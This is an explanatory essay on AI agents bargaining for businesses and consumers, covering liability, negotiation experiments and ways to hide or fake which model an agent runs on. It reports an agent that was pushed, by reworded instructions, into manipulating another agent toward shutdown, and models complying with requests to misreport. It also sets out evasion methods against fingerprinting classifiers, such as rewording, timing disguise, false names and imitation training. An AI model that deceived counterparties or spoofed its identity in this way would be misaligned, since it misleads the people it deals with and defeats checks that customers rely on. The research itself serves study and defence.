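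The workshop, with its twelve employees, is probably no better than a consumer at testing agents. But the law treats it as a business, which can leave it with less protection.

### Who bears the loss in law

Where the law treats software like a human agent, principals are by default responsible for the deals their agents make. Under the rules set out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a contract binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, whether express or implied. It also binds the principal if the agent had only ostensible authority, meaning that the principal's words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized to act. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the principal bears this risk because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the good deals and reject the bad ones.

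Principals who want to get out of a contract usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument fits the workshop's case, because it appointed the agent and €51 was within the limit. Manipulation often gets an agent to use its authority badly without exceeding it.

The workshop's better argument is that the supplier lied. Contract law commonly allows a party who was deceived into a contract to cancel it or claim damages. To do either, the owner would have to discover the lie and prove that it affected the price. The owner might also have to persuade a court that deceiving the software amounts to deceiving the workshop.

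Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognizes contracts made by automated systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, such contracts can be binding even when both sides use agents and no person reviews the deal. Individuals may be able to cancel a contract if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a provider cannot remove this right in its terms of service. It is less clear whether paying too much because of a lie would count as an error.

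Payment law draws a sharper line between consumers and companies. The table summarizes the US rules as Goodwin describes them.

| Payment | When it counts as authorized or binding | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | The consumer gave the agent the account credentials, even if it then went beyond what they intended | Consumer |
| By consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Consumer, unless the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed, in which case usually the merchant |
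| By a company's payment order, or any wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if the customer had not authorized the payment | The bank's customer |

The credit card rule gives consumers some protection that companies lack when they pay by bank transfer. But it would do little to help a consumer who received the goods they ordered and paid too much for them.

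The law firm Goodwin considers the division of risk between customers and banks sufficiently clear, but *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may have to pay for agents' mistakes because they are liable for unauthorized transfers from consumer accounts. Goodwin sees more uncertainty in disputes between users and the company that provides the agent, which courts would have to decide case by case, based on what the user requested and what records exist. The card networks have begun to write their own rules. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider.

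European law may soon deal with agents more directly. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would ban manipulative design. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the act would also address AI agents that act on people's behalf. Chargeflow reports that the act would let consumers set how freely their agents can buy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would probably not help a workshop that buys its materials from another business.

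### Why one agent would exploit another

An agent may exploit another because someone instructs it to, which can be called instructed exploitation. All the provider's agents in the tests by Gomaa and colleagues had such instructions, as did the attacking models in the jailbreaking experiments by Choi and colleagues. In uninstructed exploitation, the principal gives the agent only a goal, such as maximizing profit, and the agent deceives its counterpart because that serves the goal.

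An agent may take instructions from someone other than its principal. The researcher who controlled Ash's constitution added a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash then sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. Ash refused to follow the constitution about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. In a market, an attacker could similarly use one company's agent against another company, possibly without either company expecting it.

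People may also be more willing to let an agent cheat when they do not have to tell it to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The machines took instructions in different ways, and the table shows how many people chose complete honesty.

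| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data for training the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. The researchers think this happens because a vague goal spares people the discomfort of asking for a lie. In the plywood case, a supplier who would never tell a salesperson to invent a rival customer might still tell an agent to get the best margin it can, and then not ask how it did so.

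When people did explicitly ask for dishonesty, language models complied more often than human agents. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they would have earned more by complying. In a working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. These models are now old, and misreporting a die roll is a milder act than deceiving another party in a negotiation. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that an agent would refuse a dishonest order that a human employee might turn down.

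The dial experiment is weaker evidence that agents will exploit others without instructions. It shows which goals people are willing to set, not that a language model with a sales target will lie without being told to. The participants could easily foresee that a machine told to maximize profit would report high numbers. Affonso's simulated sellers did learn to exploit a shopping agent's biases from profits alone, but they were simple learning programs, not language models.

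In uninstructed targeting, a supplier's agent would have to identify its counterpart's model and find a weakness without anyone suggesting either step. The attackers in Choi and colleagues' experiment had help with both. Instructed targeting is the more plausible threat at first because a person or company can provide the idea, the classifier and the record of what works.

The distinction also matters for deciding who should pay. A supplier that set only a profit target can say it never asked for the lie. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Lior that would make this defence irrelevant: strict liability, under which a principal can be liable for harm its agent causes even if it was not at fault. The supplier would then have a reason to find out how its agent meets that target. The same review points out that most such proposals rely on common law, the tradition of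 England and the United States, and leave out other legal systems.

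## What happens when unequal agents bargain

Agents running on more capable models get better prices, both in simulations and in a market where people exchanged real goods. Those experiments varied which models bargained with each other, but not what one agent knew about the other's model, so the price gaps are evidence about the models' ability. In another experiment, one agent learned what its counterpart wanted, but often did no better as a result.

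The workshop could end up paying €51 a sheet because the supplier's agent bargains better or because it exploits a known weakness, and the workshop can't tell which from the price alone.

### What a weaker agent costs its principal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer, which had a budget and instructions to pay as little as possible, made the first offer. The two agents then took turns until the buyer accepted or rejected a deal or 30 rounds had passed. With five budgets for each product, there were about 20,000 negotiations.

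Each agent's instructions covered the product, the figures it was allowed to see, its goal and some rules of conduct. They did not name the other model.

On the main measure, the discount from the retail price, o3 was the best negotiator in both roles and GPT-3.5 the worst. The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

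Holding out for a high price did not always make a seller the most money. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per deal but closed few deals, and o3 also closed fewer than average. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per deal and number of deals better, and its total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better deals as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. These versions share much of their training, so the advantage seems to come from general ability rather than a quirk of one developer's models.

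To estimate the loss to users, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. Buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weak agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the buyers' loss is measured against the price and the sellers' against profit. If a product costs the seller €80 and normally sells for €100, a 3% price cut takes away 15% of the profit. The comparison covers only 39 cases in which all seven pairings of models reached a deal, so it excludes any loss from a weak agent failing to reach one.

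Some losses could occur even without a stronger opponent. Buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Other pairs kept negotiating without reaching a deal. Buyers with generous budgets also settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were still instructed to get the lowest price. The workshop's owner may therefore have lost money just by setting the ceiling at €52 instead of €48.

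A seller that knew in advance which models overspend could profit by refusing to lower its price for them. But Zhu and colleagues gave no seller this information, and their results don't show how much it would be worth.

### Strategies that need no name

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models played 15,000 negotiations, with each model again playing both buyer and seller against every model. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. The agents made binding offers with one tool and sent messages with another. This avoids a weakness in the earlier study, which relied on GPT-4o to judge from the conversation which price was on offer and whether the buyer had accepted it.

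The agents saw a description of the item, its past prices, and every offer and message in the negotiation. The rules did not give them the identity of the other side's model.

The researchers measured how much of the available gain each side captured. If the buyer's maximum is *b*, the seller's minimum is *s* and they agree on a price *p*, the gain to be divided is *b* − *s*, and

buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*).

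Suppose the timber supplier would sell for as little as €42 a sheet. The workshop will pay at most €52, so the two have €10 a sheet to divide. At a price of €46, the workshop gets 60% of that €10, and at €51 it gets 10%.

The most successful strategy was to open far from one's limit, concede in measured steps and be willing to wait. The model that captured the largest share also had the highest deal rate. As a buyer, the model that conceded most readily had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

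Bergemann and colleagues explain the result as price discrimination, or charging different customers different prices. The supplier's agent does not know what the workshop can afford, but lowering its price in steps helps it find out. If it opens at €51 and comes down a euro at a time, a buyer in a hurry accepts early and a patient one waits for a lower price. A supplier that opens at €46 will never learn that the hurried buyer would have paid €51. The supplier's agent can use this approach on any counterpart because the buyer's replies supply the information it needs.

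Stronger models captured a similar share whether the item was cheap or expensive. Weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the two sides' limits were far enough apart to make up for poor bargaining.

The researchers also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. Training them first to imitate synthetic negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain but lowered their deal rate. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for good results in practice negotiations against a single fixed opponent. This raised the deal rate again but reversed part of the increase in their share.

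An agent might learn to exploit a particular model by practicing against it, even if no one tells the agent which model it is. In this case, practice against a single opponent mostly taught the models to close deals. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad offer, so a better reward might lead to a different result. The imitation stage also made the models perform more evenly across cheap and expensive items, and this held against opponents they had not faced in training. They may therefore have learned a general skill, since a trick suited to one opponent might not carry over to others.

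### A market with real goods

Nobody owned or paid for the goods in either of these studies. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in a chat channel, and nobody could step in once trading began. In the run whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

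Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, people with better goods or more realistic prices could not choose the better agent.

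For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are roughly 13% and 12%. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38. The buyer's agent in the $65 sale was also Opus, and it made the elementary mistake of advertising that it had up to $100 to spend.

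The loss to a weaker buyer was much larger here than the 2% in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues. Second-hand goods have no fixed retail price to bargain down from, which probably leaves more room for skill. Anthropic points out that Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case haggling accounts for only part of the difference.

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap overstates what the weaker buyer lost on a given purchase, because the two averages cover different items. Comparing prices for the same item gives an estimate of $2.45.

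Anthropic does not report telling the agents which model they faced, but some learned part of this anyway. A buyer's agent that wanted 19 ping-pong balls mentioned that it was Claude, and the seller's agent replied as a fellow Claude. Every agent in the market was Claude, so this did not reveal whether the buyer's agent was Opus or Haiku.

### The model and its instructions

The employees in Project Deal gave their agents different instructions. One wanted to seem nice to colleagues, and another told the agent to open with very low offers. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from asking agents to bargain aggressively. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

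This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the others in ways that affected their deals. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.40 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as having Opus did. Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

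Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) offers a better comparison. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. The company then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Anthropic varied the agents' models and instructions, so this too is a result about ability.

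Project Swap also showed a limit to what better bargaining can achieve. Each person ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether their agent would have put each pair of books in the same order. Person and agent agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Even without a hostile counterpart, an agent that negotiates skilfully can lose value for its principal by pursuing the wrong thing.

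### Whether people noticed

Hardly anyone in Project Deal seems to have recognized the weaker agent from its deals. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with so few people, the true share who prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

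These participants had more information than an ordinary customer, who would see only one result. They still had little reason to suspect a worse deal, since $2.45 is easy to miss in the price of a used lamp or book.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the software company Salesforce used a simulated car sale to test whether an agent gets a better deal when it knows more about its counterpart. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery time, warranty and colour. The researchers randomly set how much each agent valued each term. Neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and the researchers ran 100 negotiations in each case.

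Both agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, so neither had an advantage in ability. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They disclosed the other side's preferences but not which model it ran on.

When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did much better than when neither side was informed, and the seller did worse. Informing both sides raised their combined score slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side could get at most 1.

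The agents had understood what they were told. In the reasoning they wrote before each offer, they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. To find out what went wrong afterwards, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

*g* = (1/*K*) × Σ sign(*θ*) × Δ

In both formulas, Δ is the change in one term since the agent's last offer. In the first, *d* is +1 if the agent believes its counterpart wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants less. The sum *c* measures how far the agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted. In the second, *θ* is the weight the agent gives to a term, and the sum covers the agent's own *K* most important terms. A positive *g* means the agent gained on those terms overall.

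A good negotiator makes both numbers positive in the same offer. If the supplier's agent knows that the workshop cares most about fast delivery, it can promise the plywood a week earlier and ask for one euro more per sheet. The models in the experiment tended to offer what the other side wanted without reliably asking for something in return.

The final deals depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents valued. The researchers also had agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

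Training may be part of the reason. Bergemann and colleagues argue that language models learn to be fluent and agreeable, which is poor preparation for bargaining. A model with that habit may treat the buyer's wishes as things to provide.

This is mildly reassuring about targeted manipulation. The other side's priorities are easier to use than the name of its model, because an agent would first have to infer a weakness from the name. If agents cannot reliably profit from a ranked list of priorities, it is less surprising that the attackers in Choi and colleagues' study gained nothing from knowing which model they faced.

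But the experiment is only partly relevant to the plywood case, because a false deadline takes a single message and doesn't require the planning needed to trade one term for another over many rounds. Models may also do better when price is the only issue. Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which models did exploit private information in that simpler kind of bargaining. Both models in the Salesforce experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may plan better.

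### What a small disadvantage adds up to

Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a year and pays 2% more than the $500 a stronger agent would pay for each. The company loses $10 on each order and $10,000 over the year.

If the whole loss comes from weaker bargaining, a stronger agent would recover it, and would be worth using if it cost less than $10 extra per order. The saving might not last, because suppliers can upgrade their agents too, and in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did.

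Hiding which model the buyer uses could recover only the part of the $10,000 that suppliers gain by knowing it. The bargaining studies give no basis for estimating that part, because none compared sellers that knew the buyer's model with sellers that did not.

The company could measure the total loss itself by randomly assigning its orders to two agents. If the prices of comparable orders usually vary by about 10%, 500 orders per agent would be enough to detect a 2% difference nearly nine times out of ten.

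### An experiment to separate ability from identity

Existing tournaments could provide a first clue. Researchers can predict the price in each pairing from how well the seller does against all buyers and how well the buyer does against all sellers. If a seller regularly gets a much higher price from one buyer than predicted, that buyer may have a weakness that suits the seller's usual approach. Bergemann and colleagues' design can also show which models push others into accepting deals beyond their own limits. But a seller may benefit from a buyer's weakness without identifying the buyer, so a separate experiment would have to vary the information the seller has.

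That experiment would keep the buyer's model, instructions and products the same, and vary how capable the seller's model is and what it learns about the buyer. The invented prices below show one possible result for the plywood order.

| Information given to the seller's agent | Average price with a weaker seller | Average price with a stronger seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | €46 | €48 |
| The buyer's true model name | €46 | €49 |
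| A false model name | €46 | €48 |
| A record of what works on the buyer's model | €48 | €51 |
| A similar record for a different model | €46 | €48 |

In the first row, neither seller knows anything about the buyer's model, so the stronger seller's extra €2 comes from ability alone. The true name is worth €1 to the stronger seller and nothing to the weaker one. The false name tests whether having any name makes a seller try harder, and in this example it does not. The record is worth €3 to the stronger seller and €2 to the weaker one, so the stronger seller gains more from the same information.

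The researchers would also have to ask each seller at the end which model it thought it had faced, because a seller that wasn't told might have guessed. They would need to read the messages too, because a seller could use its knowledge of the buyer to make an honest offer that the buyer finds easier to understand, and a higher price reached that way would not be manipulation.

Such an experiment would not need to be especially large. If prices again vary by about 10% between similar negotiations, running about 400 negotiations in each of the ten conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. That is about 4,000 in total, just over a quarter of the number that Bergemann and colleagues ran.

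## Hiding which model an agent runs on

The workshop's owner can try three ways of keeping the supplier from learning which model the purchasing agent runs on. The first is withholding, where nobody gives the model's name. The second is disguise, where the agent's writing or behavior is changed so that a classifier does not recognize the model. The third is a false name, where the agent claims to run on a different model. Each saves at most the €1,200 that the workshop loses because the supplier knows the model.

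### What each measure protects against

Withholding the model's name works against a supplier that has no classifier, because unaided language models are poor at guessing which model an agent runs on. Instructing the agent not to reveal the name may not be enough, because agents readily fill in a required "model" field. A harness that deletes the name from outgoing messages would be more reliable. If the supplier has a trained classifier, the agent also needs to disguise its output.

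Giving a false name can protect an agent better than giving none, because it may lead the attacker to choose the wrong trick. With the illustrative success rates used earlier, a supplier that knows nothing about the model succeeds 30% of the time, and one that believes a false name succeeds 20%. The benefit lasts only as long as suppliers believe what agents tell them. If many buyers lied, suppliers would go back to generic tricks or check each name with a classifier.

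Giving a false model name is also deception. It misleads an honest supplier that lays out its quotation to suit the named model, and it means the workshop makes false statements in a negotiation, which is what it wants protection from. Withholding the name involves no false statement. Disguise falls between the two. Rewording a message to remove a model's habits is close to withholding the name, while training an agent to pass for another model amounts to giving a false name, even if the agent never states one.

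Users also have reasons other than price to hide an agent's model. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe how a website that recognizes the model could show a prompt injection only to that model, so that an inspector using another model would see a normal page. The website could also serve confusing pages that make the agent use more computing time, at the user's expense, or refuse service to one developer's models. They did not test any of these attacks.

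### Groups of agents that see no names

The best evidence on withholding which model an agent runs on comes from agents that were supposed to cooperate. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents with a common goal, drawn from three to five open-weight model families. In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, it had to vote members out, by two-thirds majorities, until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. No agent gained anything by favouring its own family.

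The researchers varied only the labels, showing agents no model families, everyone's true family, or family names shuffled so that every agent carried a false one. To find factions, they counted how often an agent that received a message then voted the way the sender had. Software grouped the agents by these counts, and a score measured how closely the groups matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

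Groups split along the visible labels in all 24 settings that had them, 12 with true labels and 12 with false ones. They never split along model-family lines in the 12 settings without labels. The score ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 with true labels and never exceeded 0.08 without labels. The agents also formed factions when the labels were colours such as teal and coral, so the reputation of a model family can't fully explain the splits.

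These splits made it harder for groups to agree. On average, groups with true labels needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The table shows how much these effects varied. The science questions came from a difficult multiple-choice test, and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's.

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels |
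|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 9 | 100% | 96% |
| Electing a leader | 12 | 99% | 86% |
| Electing a leader | 25 | 99% | 84% |
| Voting members out | 9 | 100% | 89% |
| Voting members out | 12 | 83% | 50% |
| Answering science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| Answering science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% |

The two averages leave out the voting-out game with 25 agents, which almost no group won with or without labels. All of these tasks required a large majority, which is hard to reach in a divided group. Labels might reduce performance less in work that does not depend on a vote.

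When labels were visible, agents were noticeably more likely to adopt the votes of others with the same label, whether or not the label was true. Withholding the names was enough to prevent this, even though each agent's writing style was still visible. The researchers checked whether models could better predict messages from their own family, and the difference was small.

No agent in these groups was hostile, so the experiment does not test whether hiding names prevents exploitation. The result would matter to the workshop if it had several agents working together, such as one that searches for suppliers, one that negotiates and one that checks contracts. It does not apply to a negotiation between one buyer and one seller, because two agents cannot form factions.

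Names can also change how two agents treat each other, in ways that are hard to predict. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a game in which each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If a player contributed *C* points and the two together contributed *T*, the player's gain for the round was

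(10 − *C*) + 1.6 × *T* / 2.

Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so a player earned the most by contributing nothing, although the pair earned the most in total if both contributed everything. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, a copy of itself.

In the first study, telling a model that it was playing with a copy of itself changed its average contribution by up to about 4 points out of 10. Qwen3 gave up to 4.2 points more when instructed to be selfish and up to 3.4 points less when instructed to put the common good first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly showed the same pattern, but Llama 4 did not.

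The effect was fragile. In a second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, and the largest change was 1.3 points. In a third, four real copies of a model played together, and Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing with copies of itself. Only some of the differences were statistically significant, and the four models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If the effect carries over to bargaining, a supplier's agent that takes the workshop's agent for a copy of itself might become more or less generous, and the workshop could not tell which in advance.

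### Rewriting what the agent says

A simple disguise is to have a second model reword everything the agent writes. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tested this against LLMmap, the tool that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. They used nine small open models, each of which LLMmap had identified in at least 18 of 20 attempts. A different model, picked at random from the nine, reworded each answer before LLMmap received it.

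Identification fell from between 90% and 100% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. The wording of the instructions to the second model mattered a great deal. Across seven versions, LLMmap's average accuracy ranged from 24% to 47%. The researchers ranked the versions by

score = 0.5 × *similarity* + 0.5 × (1 − *identification rate*),

where similarity compares the meaning of the answer before and after rewording, with 1 for identical meaning. The best version had a similarity of 0.956 and an identification rate of 0.244, for a score of 0.856.

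High similarity is little reassurance in a negotiation. The measure compares numerical summaries of two texts, and two offers that differ only in a price or a delivery date would probably have almost the same summary. Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that rewording loses the exact text. The workshop would need its harness to stop the second model from changing figures and contract terms, and would pay for an extra model call with every message.

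They also warn that a pattern may emerge over repeated tests. Suppose a classifier names the right model in 30% of conversations and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten others. After 20 conversations, the right model would be its most frequent answer about 80% of the time. A regular supplier could collect that many conversations in a few months.

Kurian and colleagues report no test against a classifier trained on reworded answers. Such training defeated the disguises in the next experiment.

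### Changing how the agent behaves

Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained a classifier to identify browsing agents from their clicks and timing, tested two ways to disguise an agent. In one, they added random delays between actions, because timing was the strongest clue. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, and longer delays reduced it further. After they retrained it on delayed visits, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked, which keys they used and how often they followed links. The delays also slow the agent down.

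The other disguise was a fixed browsing procedure in the agent's instructions, meant to make all models behave alike. In one shopping task, it cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining the classifier on agents that followed the procedure raised F1 to 0.955, slightly higher than with no disguise. A classifier trained on both ordinary and disguised agents scored 0.889 on the ordinary ones and 0.910 on the disguised ones, so a website would not need to know in advance whether an agent was disguised.

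To retrain the classifier, an attacker needs examples of known models using the same disguise. These are easy to get if the disguise comes with a popular harness, since the attacker can install the harness too. A disguise that the workshop wrote itself and never published would be harder to reproduce. The experiments do not show how well a classifier trained on one disguise works on another.

### Telling the agent to lie

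Pasquini and colleagues tested whether instructions could hide which models attacking agents run on. They told six models never to reveal their name, version or maker, and to answer "google/gemini-3.6-flash" or one of two other false names whenever asked. The agents then tried to break into a decoy server that required a model name and several pieces of writing.

When instructed to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, because the agents' style barely changed. The test favoured the style classifier, which had already seen the same models, harnesses and task. It does much worse in less familiar settings, whether or not the agents lie about their names.

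The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if the classifier has writing samples from that model, and otherwise going by style. This correction raised accuracy against the lying agents from 8% to 79%, because the classifier had no samples under any of the three false names. An agent that falsely gave the name of a model the classifier had samples from would get past the rule. The attacker would then have to compare name with style every time and decide which to believe when they disagree.

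An operator may be able to hide which model an agent runs on without telling the agent to lie. Del Giudice and colleagues asked four models which family they belonged to. Without a label, the models named their own family in 35% of answers. When the instructions gave them a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. An agent could therefore pass on a false name that it has no reason to doubt. This would mislead the supplier as badly as a deliberate lie, and whoever wrote the instructions would be responsible.

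### Passing for another model

A more thorough disguise is to train a model to answer as another would. Dishonest companies could do this to sell a cheap model as an expensive one. Customers can use fingerprinting to check that they are getting the model they pay for, and Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied whether a seller could cheat this check.

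Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the expensive model's answers to the kind of questions that the check uses.
2. Train the cheap model to give similar answers, adjusting only a small set of added parameters to keep the cost down.
3. Have the cheap model write several answers to each question, keep the one that a copy of the classifier most readily accepts, and train on those answers as well.

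Within a model family, this training usually fooled LLMmap. It misidentified the small model as its larger relative in 95% of tests for Google's Gemma, 80% for Microsoft's Phi-3 and 76% for Alibaba's Qwen2, compared with 12% or less beforehand. Across families, the success rates were only 0% and 6%. Another classifier, which uses replies to ordinary chat questions, was fooled more often across families (more than 95% of tests) than within them (59% to 71%). A disguise that works against one method of identification may therefore fail against another, and a company hiding its model would not know which method a supplier was using.

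Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why such imitation can work. They prove that, for a single layer of the network, a small adjustment cannot make a weaker model match a stronger one on every possible input. The weaker model can come close when the questions are few and similar, and a sufficiently crude classifier can be unable to distinguish the two at all. A supplier's agent that asks varied questions about plywood would be harder to fool than one that always sends the same eight questions.

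The trained models sounded like their larger relatives without becoming as capable. The small Gemma model scored 38% on a broad knowledge test before and after training, compared with 59% for the model it imitated. All the models were small and from older generations. This training requires access to a model's parameters, so a company that rents a closed model could not do it without the developer's help.

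### What secrecy costs

Such a disguise could also mislead the workshop. If its software provider advertises a strong negotiating model but secretly runs a cheaper one, fingerprinting is one of the few ways to find out. Methods that hide a model from a hostile supplier can also hide it from a paying customer, or from a company trying to identify the agent that attacked its servers.

Hiding the model's name also prevents honest counterparts from using it to help. Some models explain a problem better to a weak solver when they know which model the solver is. A supplier's agent that knew which model the purchasing agent runs on might similarly choose a format that model reads reliably. Without the name, a supplier that noticed the purchasing agent repeatedly misreading quantities would also have more trouble reporting the fault to the model's developer.

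Hiding the model's name no longer protects the workshop once its suppliers learn it. Suppose the workshop deals with 30 suppliers, and each has a 5% chance per year of learning the name from a job advertisement, a careless message or a classifier. The chance that at least one finds out within a year is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and if suppliers share what they learn, the others will then know too. The workshop can restore secrecy by changing models, but it would have to test the new one and might get a worse negotiator.

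### Three things an agent can disclose

People who argue about disclosure often conflate three facts: that a party to a conversation is an agent, whom it acts for, and which model it runs on. The workshop could tell every supplier the first two and still withhold the model's name.

Existing disclosure rules mostly concern whether someone is dealing with a machine. California's bot law forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its being artificial in order to encourage a sale. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Both rules protect people, and neither requires an agent to tell another agent which model it runs on.

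In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over its browser Comet, which has an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argues that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected Amazon accounts, but an appeals court paused the order later that month. Amazon can tell Comet apart from a human shopper, and decide whether to admit it, without knowing which model it uses.

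In a contract, knowing whom an agent acts for matters more than knowing which model it runs on. A supplier needs to know who will pay for 400 sheets of plywood, and the workshop buying them needs to know whom to sue if a claimed rival customer turns out to be invented. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much like an aircraft's registration, that others can use to look up information about it. They point out that without one, people may not know whom to investigate after an incident or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They consider identifiers most useful where systems make payments or contact real people.

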